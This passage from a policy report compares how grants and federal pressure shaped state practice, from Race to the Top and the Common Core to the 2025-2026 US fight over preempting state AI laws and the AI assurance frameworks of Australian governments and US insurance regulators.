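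Some of the variation was built into the rules. The National Council on Teacher Quality, which campaigns for using test scores in teacher evaluations, examined 30 states that required pupils' progress to count significantly. In 28 of them, a teacher whose pupils made poor progress could still be rated effective, according to Spaces4Learning's *Despite Reforms, Most States Allow Teachers to Earn Effective Ratings* (2017). The group's president blamed state education agencies for creating "giant loopholes" in the laws. A funder would not have found these loopholes by reading only the statutes.

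The reforms also had no measurable benefit for pupils on average. Bleiberg and colleagues compared pupils before and after the new systems began, using the different years in which states introduced them. They could rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in maths and one percentage point in high school graduation. By the researchers' rough estimate, schools were spending $2 billion a year on evaluation. The average may hide differences between states. The Hechinger Report describes an earlier version of the study in which the reforms worked very well in about six states and results fell in about six others.

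Earlier studies had found that rigorous evaluation raised achievement in some large urban districts that led the movement. Bleiberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why these gains did not extend to whole states, including political opposition, local control of schools and a lack of capacity. Teachers also faced more pressure without higher pay. A district that designs and believes in its own evaluation system may get results that one complying with a state mandate does not.

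### Unwilling states and overstretched districts

GAO's *Race to the Top* (2015) surveyed all 19 grant winners and a representative sample of the school districts that received money. Its results help distinguish unwillingness from inability. State officials said their hardest task was keeping the support of people such as legislators and teachers' representatives. One said the teachers' union was trying to undo part of the evaluation system and the legislature was trying to reverse the adoption of common standards, though the system and the standards had both been key elements of the state's application.

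Districts, which had to carry out most of the reforms, were more worried about money and staff. About a third said finances were very or extremely challenging in each of the main areas of reform, and 45% said the same about offering salaries high enough to recruit people. Rural districts had more trouble than urban and suburban ones, yet GAO found no federal assistance designed for rural needs in the most difficult reform areas. States generally had to pass at least half their award to districts, but this came to only about 1% to 2% of a district's budget.

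Staff shortages delayed reforms from the start. By June 2011 the early winners had spent only about 12% of their first-year money, partly because they struggled to hire qualified people. GAO found in 2013 that most winners had missed their target date for new evaluation systems. Some districts trained existing staff instead of creating posts they couldn't fund later. This was sensible, but it limited the new capacity a four-year grant could buy.

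Once the federal pressure ended, some states dropped requirements that had made teacher ratings matter, but most kept more detailed rating scales. A 2015 law, the Every Student Succeeds Act, gave states more freedom over evaluation. By 2019 nine states had stopped requiring test scores in teacher evaluations, and the number requiring annual evaluations for all teachers had fallen from 27 to 22, according to Chalkbeat's *No thanks, Obama* (2019). THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* (2019) lists Alaska, whose governor had been so keen not to fall behind, among the states that changed course. Only 17 states required more than two rating categories in 2011, but 41 still did in 2019, according to Education Week (2019).

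### The Common Core

The Common Core, the standards that Race to the Top rewarded, sets out what pupils should learn in English and maths in each year of school. Associations of governors and state school chiefs coordinated its development, and the federal government was not directly involved. By the end of 2010, 43 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, and three more states followed in 2011, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Common Core State Standards (inc. Race to the Top) (2009)*.

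Federal incentives contributed to the speed of adoption. Besides the points in Race to the Top, the federal government gave $362 million to two groups of states developing shared tests. From 2011 it also required states seeking relief from No Child Left Behind to adopt standards that prepared pupils for college and careers, and the Common Core was the obvious way to do so.

Federal support then made the standards a political target. Some Republican governors who had backed the Common Core, including Bobby Jindal of Louisiana and Scott Walker of Wisconsin, later turned against it. Education Week (2017) reports that the standards became a political liability after the financial incentives, while teachers struggled to find suitable materials and worried about new exams. In 2015 Congress barred the federal government from making funding conditional on participation.

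Much of the retreat from the standards was cosmetic. Of the 46 states that had adopted them, eight had repealed or withdrawn them, 21 had changed them and 17 had left them alone, according to a count by the research firm Abt Associates (Sparks, 2017). The Education Commission of the States' *State Info Request Common Core Standards and Assessments* notes that an exact count of departures is difficult because so many states revised the standards without replacing them. In nine states that made changes, Abt found that more than three-quarters of the standards in maths or English were untouched. Where changes were this small, politicians could tell voters that they had restored local control while teachers kept using nearly the same standards.

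The text of the Common Core has lasted well. In 2025 dozens of states were still using its maths standards, some under new names, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Some 15 years after disastrous debut, Common Core Math endures in many* (2025). Florida and Oklahoma had dropped them by then, although Florida was one of the nine states that had made only modest changes by 2017. The standards have probably survived partly because replacing them means buying new textbooks and retraining teachers, and a state gains little by being different. In this respect they resemble the shared reporting form in the matching game, which stays in use without further payment once everyone has adopted it.

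The shared tests fared worse, as most states had joined at least one of the two testing groups in 2010 but many had left by 2016. Without a common test, it is harder to tell whether pupils in two states with the same standards are learning the same things. The standards also leave the curriculum to states and districts, so one can infer little from them about what happens in a classroom, even when they are identical.

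### Australia paid for finished reforms

Australia's National Competition Policy linked payment more closely to results. In 1995 the federal, state and territory governments agreed to open protected parts of the economy to competition. States promised to restructure electricity, gas and water supply and to review about 1,800 laws that restricted competition. Much of the extra tax revenue from a stronger economy would go to the federal government, so it agreed to share the gains with the states and paid them more than A$5 billion between 1997 and 2006.

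An independent body, the National Competition Council, assessed each state's progress before the payments and recommended deductions where a state had fallen short. The federal treasurer made the final decision. Western Australia, for example, lost some of its money after it kept its restrictions on shop opening hours. But a state could keep a restriction without penalty if it showed that the public benefits exceeded the costs, so the policy did not require identical laws.

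The reforms changed much more than statutes. States broke up electricity monopolies and connected their power systems in a shared market. In 2005 the Productivity Commission estimated that productivity and price changes in energy, transport and other infrastructure during the 1990s had raised Australia's national income by about 2.5%. The Commission also thought the payments had helped keep the reforms going. The policy was only one cause of these changes, and many governments around the world were restructuring their utilities at the time.

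The council also had an easier job than an inspector of schools or AI systems would have. It could easily see whether a state had split up its electricity company, much as a port official can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks. Checking whether thousands of officials have assessed risks carefully takes far more people and must be repeated every year.

### Paying for cybersecurity capacity

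The US Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021, with $1 billion over four years, to make weak governments more capable. To qualify, a state had to set up a planning committee and write a cybersecurity plan for federal approval. It also had to pass at least 80% of the money to local governments and spend at least a quarter of it in rural areas. The share of the cost that states had to contribute rose from 10% in the first year to 40% in the last, making the program harder for poorer governments to afford.

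Grant recipients also had to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a self-assessment that many local governments had joined by 2024. Participation therefore probably grew partly because grants required it, not only because governments were interested in benchmarking.

GAO reported in 2025 that, by August 2024, about $172 million had gone to 33 states and territories for 839 projects, such as hiring contractors, replacing old equipment and introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. These are changes in practice, and many small towns could not have paid for them. But the money had been slow to arrive, and a count of projects doesn't show whether towns became harder to attack or caught up with richer cities.

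The programme also shows that capacity built with temporary funding can be fragile. A town can keep a firewall after the grant ends, but it must still pay someone to monitor it. The programme's four years of funding ended with the 2025 fiscal year, and its legal authority lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived that authority in a stopgap law in November, but only until the end of January 2026. States therefore entered 2026 still spending earlier awards, with no assurance of new ones.

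### Which features went with changed practice?

The size of the payment mattered less than one might expect. South Dakota changed its drinking age with less than half of 1% of its budget at stake, and California passed school reforms but received no money for them, while several states turned down billions for Medicaid. Small sums can be enough to change a law when politicians don't strongly object to the change. Changing what thousands of officials do is more expensive, and the 1% to 2% that Race to the Top added to district budgets was probably too little to do it evenly.

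Verification seems the factor most likely to have made a difference, although much of the evidence comes from Australia's competition payments. What the payer verified seems to matter more than how often. Race to the Top's regular reports and site visits measured each state's progress against the plan it had written, so they did not ensure that a teacher's poor rating meant the same thing in Tennessee as in New York. That would have required comparing how evaluators in different states judged similar teachers.

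Whether changes lasted depended partly on how long the incentives did. The highway penalty is permanent, and the drinking age is still 21 in every state almost 40 years after the last state complied. Some states began to abandon their evaluation rules within four years of the 2015 law. The Common Core remained after its incentives ended, but mainly as a text, which was cheaper to keep than to replace. Enforcement is unlikely to last in the same way, because it costs money every year that a state could save by stopping.

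The case for funding capacity is that states and districts repeatedly blamed delays on a lack of staff and money, and governments in better financial shape adopted more reforms. But neither Race to the Top nor the cybersecurity programme has produced good evidence that extra money closed the gap between strong and weak governments. More capacity also wouldn't have overcome opposition in states where legislators and unions wanted to undo the reforms.

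## Has federal pressure aligned American states' AI laws?

Federal pressure has probably stopped or weakened some state AI laws, but it has not made state laws uniform. The grants in the previous section rewarded states for adopting rules, whereas since 2025 some American politicians have threatened to withhold money from states that regulate AI. Even a state short of staff or money can comply, because it only has to do nothing. If every state complied, their practice would be consistent because none of them would regulate AI.

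### The failed moratorium of 2025

The first attempt came in June 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a ten-year pause on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The bill would have added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) and required states to stop enforcing their AI laws in return. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it, and the programme has $42.45 billion for 56 states and territories.

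Senators disagreed about how much money was at risk. Cruz said the condition covered only the new $500 million. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the wording would let the federal government take back the original $42.45 billion and reissue it with the condition attached. In her example, Utah could have lost access to $317 million without asking for any of the new money. The final drafts seem to have been narrower. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, Bullock (2025) concludes that only states that chose to take a share of the $500 million were at risk.

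The Senate removed the pause by 99 votes to 1, so Cruz's own party had also abandoned it.

### How the executive order works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. In it, he objected to a patchwork of 50 state regimes and called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot override state law, so Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to use federal grants as leverage.

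The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and a notice making states with such laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed. It also required every agency to consider adding a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could still receive a discretionary grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

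In the earlier grant game, a state could pass a strict law, collect the money and quietly enforce the law laxly. Here, the grant would reward lax enforcement itself, so a state could be paid to leave its AI law on the books unenforced. Counting statutes would therefore be even more misleading than usual.

The BEAD money at stake is about $21 billion in "non-deployment funds", left over after a 2025 reorganisation of the programme. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, told states to choose cheaper ways of connecting homes and withdrew its approval for other uses, such as teaching digital skills.

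### Would the threat hold up in court?

McGrail, who works for an AI safety advocacy group, thinks states have the better legal argument (*The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, 2026). Congress set each state's share of BEAD broadband money using a formula based on how many places lack broadband. The NTIA can reject a state's spending plan, but any money the state fails to use goes back through the same formula. If the NTIA denied a state its share because of an AI law, it would override the formula.

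The order's rationale is that AI applications rely on fast networks, so fragmented AI rules also threaten the broadband programme. McGrail objects that the same reasoning would let the NTIA punish a state for its cryptocurrency rules.

The Supreme Court's rulings on the drinking age and Medicaid would make it harder for states to argue that the threat is coercive. West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, would face a one-time loss of roughly $570 million, or about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion annual budget.

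States might also struggle to challenge funding decisions in court, because the BEAD statute requires judges to uphold the NTIA's decisions unless they involve corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, but that department's grants had no such protection from review. Bullock points out that states could win in court and still wait years for the money, which may deter some from regulating.

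The threat to withhold broadband money also affects states unequally. Bullock cites the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the 2025 debate that small conservative states with limited budgets and large rural populations need the money. California and New York can afford to give it up and keep their laws. Party politics adds to this difference, since Democrats in California may gain votes by defying Trump, while Republicans in a rural state would rather not quarrel with him. Rich states will probably end up with strict rules and poor states with none, widening the gap between them.

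How much the threat deters a state also depends on whether its legislators expect the federal government to act. If West Virginia's legislators saw a one in four chance of losing $570 million, the expected loss would be about $140 million, and they would pass an AI law only if they thought it was worth more than that. Each missed federal deadline makes the loss seem less likely, which lowers the expected cost of passing the law.

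### What federal agencies had done by December 2026

| Task in the order | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce list of "onerous" laws | 11 March | No sign of publication |
| Commerce notice on BEAD money | 11 March | No sign of publication |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on preemption | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July, not final |
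| Recommendation to Congress | No date | Released on 20 March |
| Federal Communications Commission inquiry into a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |

Commerce almost certainly did not publish its list on time. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had missed the deadline, and the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* confirmed a few days later that there was still no list. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote the same in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summed up the year's main federal attempts as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. Some websites claim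 that Commerce did publish the list on time. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives the date as 11 March and names four laws from Colorado, California and New York, but it doesn't reproduce any government document.

No state appears to have lost broadband money because of an AI law, although states are still waiting for the non-deployment funds. NTIA head Arielle Roth told a House subcommittee on 30 June that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition (Roll Call 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). She promised guidance on the funds that summer. In September the NTIA directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but said further guidance would not come right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month a bipartisan group of senators was still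 asking for that guidance (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

Because the delay affects states with and without AI laws, a state has so far gained nothing by holding back.

Some Democrats suspected that the NTIA was quietly penalizing California and Illinois, the only states whose construction plans it had not approved by late June. A California congresswoman found it hard to believe that this was a coincidence. Roth denied treating the two states differently, and both later got their approval. California accepted $1.4 billion in November. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the conditions the state disputed concerned net neutrality and telephone service, not AI.

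The March recommendation to Congress, called a "national policy framework", is a four-page list of priorities that calls for Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It gives states no common principles to follow. Bullock had already noticed that supporters of preemption liked to call it a "federal framework", because voters prefer the idea of a national AI policy to that of blocking state ones.

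The FTC's proposal relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The theory is that this ban overrides a state law against algorithmic discrimination because the state law may force an AI system to give untrue answers, which would deceive consumers. Bullock considered this argument weak when the order first set it out. Colorado's law banned only discrimination that was already unlawful, and an untrue answer isn't deceptive if the company tells consumers enough to avoid misleading them. As far as he knew, the FTC had never used the ban to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

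### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado is the only state that the federal government has clearly confronted in court over an AI law. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in certain AI systems and to keep extensive records of their efforts. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the executive order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

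In mid-June, the Associated Press nevertheless reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) that the White House had given no sign it would go to court against a state's AI law or withhold money. The story was right about the money but overlooked the Colorado case, which the Justice Department had joined seven weeks earlier. The AP may have missed it because the department joined a private company's suit instead of filing its own, and because the department's announcement didn't mention the new task force.

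Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department joined. Jung writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later, while Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits. Both accounts can be true if the court was only putting the agreed pause into effect.

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis replaced Colorado's AI law with a weaker one, which relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The FTC seems to have taken little account of the change, since Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal it issued seven weeks later still singled out the repealed law.

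Jung counts the case as the task force's first win, which seems to give the task force too much credit. The lawsuits probably gave Colorado's politicians a deadline, but many of them already wanted a weaker law. Polis, a Democrat, had criticised the act he signed and even supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it. Without federal involvement, Colorado would still have faced xAI's suit and might well have rewritten the law.

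### Utah and Virginia hold back

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required frontier AI developers to publish safety plans. The White House sent a letter opposing the bill, and the legislature dropped it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct pressure on Republican allies in Utah and Florida as one of the administration's three main tactics, along with the executive order and attempts at preemption.

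The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but most bills fail even without one. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, were the most popular AI topic of the year in state legislatures, and by July 2026 states had enacted 14 of the more than 100 bills introduced on them.

The best evidence that the broadband threat worked comes from Virginia, where the legislator who held bills back cited it as a reason. Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chairs the technology committee in the state's House of Delegates, told WHRO (2026) that AI bills couldn't clash with the executive order, conflict with Virginia's data protection law or cost the state much. He also turned his own bill, which would have certified trustworthy AI providers, into a study. He explained in Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) that $1.48 billion of broadband money was at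 stake.

That figure was probably too high, because the order threatened only the non-deployment funds. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) puts Virginia's exposure at more than $800 million. One of the stalled bills dealt with chatbots and children, even though the White House had said it would not target child protection. The order tells officials to leave child safety laws out of their recommendation to Congress, but Bullock notes that this exception doesn't cover the sections on lawsuits and grants. Without a published list, cautious legislators had to guess which bills were safe, so the missed deadline may have made the threat both broader and less believable.

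Virginia also shows that the threat can work outside poor conservative states. Democrats control its government, and it is richer than most states. Hayes saw one benefit in the delay, since Virginia could learn from other states' laws before writing its own.

### What the national counts show

States are still regulating AI. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives the most careful count of new laws.

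| | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States enacting them | 39 | 29 |

The number of laws fell by 10%, and the number of states passing them fell by about a quarter. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session, but even if all ten had passed one, the total would have been 39 states, compared with 46 in all of 2025. Part of the drop occurred because four state legislatures, including that of Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

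Babwah Brennen sees no simple pattern by party or money in which states passed AI laws. If the broadband threat explained the drop, the states that held back should have had more money at stake. Their average BEAD allocation was higher, at $921 million against $742 million in the states that passed laws, but this gap depends heavily on California, which had a very large allocation and was still in session. Counting California among the states with AI laws reverses the gap, with those states averaging $874 million and the rest $780 million. Party control also made little difference, with AI laws passed in about 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control.

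Federal pressure may have had more influence on which subjects states chose. State laws passed in 2026 concentrated on child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The order had listed the first two among the subjects that federal legislation should leave to states. Two states, both Democratic, passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and six Democratic and eight Republican states did so in 2026. Broad bans on algorithmic discrimination, which the order explicitly criticised, almost disappeared from state legislation.

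Babwah Brennen thinks chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention without Trump's order, and governors had been vetoing broad AI bills before he signed it. The order may have helped states converge on a set of topics, but comparing two years cannot separate its effect from that of public worry about children and electricity prices. Agreeing on topics is also easier than agreeing on what laws should require. Republican chatbot bills, for example, were more likely than Democratic ones to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

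The threat did not deter the states most committed to frontier rules. California and New York kept the laws they had passed in 2025, and Illinois added its own in 2026 with almost unanimous support from both parties. The Illinois law's sponsor told the Associated Press that the state was "pretty independent." On 1 December 2026, a technology trade association reported that state AI regulation had expanded during the year, with interest from both parties (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

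### The FRONTIER Act and the argument over a federal floor

Lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, so an administration that wants uniformity needs Congress to pass a law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Members of both parties attacked the draft.

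The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. But the three areas closed to them are central to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

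In an explanation of the bill published on 19 November, Trahan called for a federal floor instead. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Her version has better prospects than it did in June because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose five states have rules that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for strictness, and Congress can set a federal rule at 60.

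| | Scores that apply in the five states | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state rules | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 28.3 |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single federal rule | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Federal floor | 60, 60, 60, 80, 100 | 72 | 16 |

The moratorium and the single rule are equally consistent, but the moratorium leaves everyone unprotected. The floor removes less variation, but it is the only option that raises the average level of protection. These scores describe the rules on paper, and practice would depend on who enforced them.

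Supporters of a single rule argue that 50 sets of requirements are expensive to follow, particularly for start-ups, and weaken the United States against China. Two House Republicans made this case in *Reps Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy Send Letter Department Commerce Secretary*, which reports that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50% more than the year before. But such counts exaggerate the burden because, as MultiState notes, most state AI laws, such as those creating study committees or school guidelines, require nothing of companies that develop or use AI. The argument about start-ups is also weak for frontier laws, which apply to developers of very large models. Some in the industry don't want broad preemption either. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

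State legislators reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Their allies in Washington add that Congress never authorised the broadband condition. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She has co-sponsored a bill to repeal the executive order.

EPIC mainly disputes who has the power to preempt state laws. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president cannot cancel them, and the group told the FTC that the agency can't either. A federal statute would remove that objection, but not EPIC's criticism that the March framework does too little to restrain dangerous AI systems.

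Under a federal floor, courts or a federal agency would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which is harder than comparing the scores in the example. Illinois requires an outside audit every year. If the federal law required faster incident reports but no audit, neither law would be stricter in every respect, and a developer could argue in court that the federal one should prevail.

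## How similar are the AI rules that states, provinces and member countries have adopted?

AI rules are most alike where governments copied a finished text. By May 2026, 24 American states and the District of Columbia had issued almost the same bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions. Where governments agreed only on principles, as in Australia and ASEAN, their rules differ on basic points, such as which systems need an assessment. These comparisons cover formal adoption only.

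### What Australia's governments agreed to

Australia's national framework of June 2024 lists ways for government agencies to apply eight existing ethics principles, such as fairness and accountability. Under the framework, agencies should write down why they want to use AI, try it on a small scale, monitor it and tell the people it affects. They should also be ready to switch it off if they can't fix a serious problem.

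Most of the Australian Government's text is advice. It uses "will" mainly for existing legal duties, such as obeying privacy and anti-discrimination law, and "should" for nearly everything else. The wording on outside scrutiny is weaker still, as governments only "should consider" review bodies for high-risk uses. They should follow technical standards "where practical", and not every use of AI needs all the listed practices.

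The framework also leaves each government to decide which systems its rules cover. It quotes the OECD's definition of AI but suggests avoiding "definitional complexities" by giving staff practical triggers, such as a vendor describing its product as AI. Two states could follow this advice and still assess quite different sets of systems.

The framework doesn't require governments to report on their progress or meet a deadline, names no body to check what they do, and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Governments promised only to share what they learn and to use it in later versions of the framework. One of the practices is for each government to keep a register of its uses of AI, their purposes and their limitations. An outsider could easily check this, but the framework doesn't say that the register has to be public.

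### What the states and territories wrote

| State or territory | Main instruments | Mandatory? | Who assesses what |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Assurance framework, March 2022, since redesigned as the AI Assessment Framework | Yes | Agencies assess all uses of AI |
| Western Australia | AI Policy and Assurance Framework, March 2024 | Yes | Project leads assess any system driven by AI or automated decision-making |
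| Australian Capital Territory (ACT) | Draft AI policy, July 2024 | Yes, under the draft | Departments assess custom-built, novel and generative AI |
| Queensland | AI governance policy, issued after the national framework | Yes, for governance arrangements | Agencies set up their own governance, with the national framework as advice on evaluation |
| Victoria | Privacy guidance, April 2021, and AI recordkeeping policy, March 2024 | Guidance on assessment | Organisations should assess privacy risks when AI uses personal information |
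| South Australia | Guideline on large language models, 2023 | Guidance | Covers the use of language model tools |
| Tasmania | None in the national framework's list of guidance | | |
| Northern Territory | None in the national framework's list of guidance | | |

The list that leaves out Tasmania and the Northern Territory covers only guidance on generative AI as of June 2024. It also leaves out Western Australia, which already had a policy, so a government missing from the list may still have had rules.

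The rules differ most clearly on outside review. In New South Wales, an agency must refer a system to a committee of experts and officials if its assessment finds a high or critical risk. The committee's advice isn't binding, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. In Western Australia, a project goes to an advisory board if it still carries a mid-range or higher risk after safeguards, costs more than A$5 million, or received money from a particular state fund, according to the WA Government. Queensland had no central oversight body in 2025, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

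Western Australia, New South Wales and the ACT endorsed the same principles but would treat the same purchase differently. Suppose a department in each spends A$6 million on a commercial product that flags suspicious invoices. The product contains no generative AI, and the department uses it as the vendor intended and judges the risk to be low. In Western Australia, the department would have to assess the product and, because of the price, send the result to the board. In New South Wales, it would have to assess the product but would not need outside review. The ACT Government (2024) draft would exempt the product because the policy leaves out standard uses of commercial software.

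The ACT draft goes further than the other two on record-keeping. Each project needs four named officers, normally four different people, responsible for the system, its technical upkeep, its data and project management. Departments must also send project summaries to an advisory group twice a year for an AI register, and the government may publish a shortened version. This requirement fairly directly applies the national framework's advice to keep a register. The draft's stated purpose is to implement the national principles and framework, so it's the best Australian example of national influence.

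Victoria has treated the framework more as a reference. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *Prompt action* (2024) called it a "useful guide and check" for public bodies, but said it didn't replace their existing privacy, security and state policy requirements. Queensland refers agencies to the framework for advice on evaluating AI, but the Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* requires them to base their governance arrangements on ISO 38507, an international standard on how organisations should govern their use of AI. The national framework also lists that standard as one governments could follow.

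### Which came first?

Much of the similarity between Australian governments did not come from the national framework. New South Wales began requiring assessments in March 2022, more than two years before the framework, and was the first government in the world to do so, according to the framework itself. The original rule covered AI systems built for a particular purpose. According to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*, the rule appeared weeks after the state's ombudsman revealed that Revenue NSW had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts, in some cases emptying the bank accounts of vulnerable people. The state seems more likely to have acted because of this scandal than to match other states.

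The New South Wales rules then influenced the national ones. The national framework recommends the state's self-assessment as a model and draws on the existing practices of several governments. The NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* claims that the state's safeguards formed the foundation of the national model. The national text largely supports this claim, although the state has an interest in making it. The ACT draft draws on both the national and the New South Wales frameworks, so New South Wales also had some direct influence on another jurisdiction.

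Western Australia's framework also came out three months before the national one. The two governments with the clearest assessment duties therefore adopted them without a national agreement, although both may have known what ministers were discussing. Counting them as successes of national coordination would be the mistake Downs and colleagues warned about, since these governments would have complied anyway.

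New South Wales and Western Australia have also diverged on which AI systems need outside review. Around 2024, New South Wales limited outside review to systems with a high remaining risk, according to InnovationAus' *WA govt names inaugural AI advisory board members*. Western Australia's threshold is lower. New South Wales has since redesigned its assessment to cover newer technology such as AI agents and to make the form easier to complete, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. These changes may be sensible, but each state makes them on its own schedule, and the national framework has no procedure for getting the other states to adopt them.

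The ministers who agreed the framework have given AI only modest attention in 2026. In February, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2026) discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and made emerging technologies a standing agenda item. AI was not among its priorities for the year, which included digital identity, data sharing and services organised around life events. The ministers' September communiqué doesn't mention AI. Neither document reports progress on the framework or mentions plans for a new version, though communiqués are short and officials may be working on AI between meetings.

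The same ministers were much more specific about digital driving licences. In February they agreed which credentials should work nationwide and which international technical standards to use, but let each government choose when to start. A licence is not much use in a neighbouring state whose equipment can't read it, so every government gains from matching the others. A state that assesses AI systems differently from its neighbours has no comparable problem, as the matching game would suggest.

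### A template for insurance regulators

American states regulate insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model rules that states can adopt. In December 2023 it approved a model bulletin on AI that is practically a form, with blanks for the state's name and statute numbers (NAIC, 2023).

Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for any AI that makes or supports decisions about matters such as prices and claims. The programme should cover governance, risk controls, internal audits and AI bought from other companies, and make senior managers responsible. Insurers should also tell customers that they use AI. The bulletin includes a long list of documents that examiners may request.

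The model bulletin creates no new offence. It has no authority of its own, as Hilton (2026) notes in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, and relies on existing state laws against unfair trade practices, unfair claims handling and discriminatory prices. This made it easy to adopt, because an insurance department can issue a bulletin explaining existing law without waiting for new legislation.

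Adoption was fast at first and then almost stopped. The totals below are based on adoption dates recorded by the NAIC (2026) and count the District of Columbia as a state.

| Period | New adopters | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 13 | 13 |
| July–December 2024 | 8 | 21 |
| January–June 2025 | 3 | 24 |
| July–December 2025 | 1 | 25 |
| January–April 2026 | 0 | 25 |

Adoption looks like the upper part of the usual S-shaped curve, but it has levelled off at about half of the possible adopters. Another four states have their own rules or guidance, and 22 have neither.

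California, Colorado and Texas issued their own rules before the model existed, and New York issued its own in July 2024. As in the matching game, states with their own systems may have seen too little reason to switch. Their rules also differ from one another. The Texas guidance dates from 2020 and isn't specifically about AI, according to Carlton Fields' *States Decode Their Expectations on Insurers' Use of AI*. Colorado's regulation is binding and at first applied to life insurers. In December 2024 the state proposed extending it to car and health insurance, and amendments took effect in October 2025.

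Party politics mattered less here than in many other fields. Republican-leaning Alaska, Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia adopted the bulletin, as did Democratic-leaning Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and Washington. This mix is unusual given the partisan pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found. Insurance regulators have a strong professional network and work on a technical subject that few voters follow. They also deal with many of the same national companies, which prefer one set of expectations to fifty.

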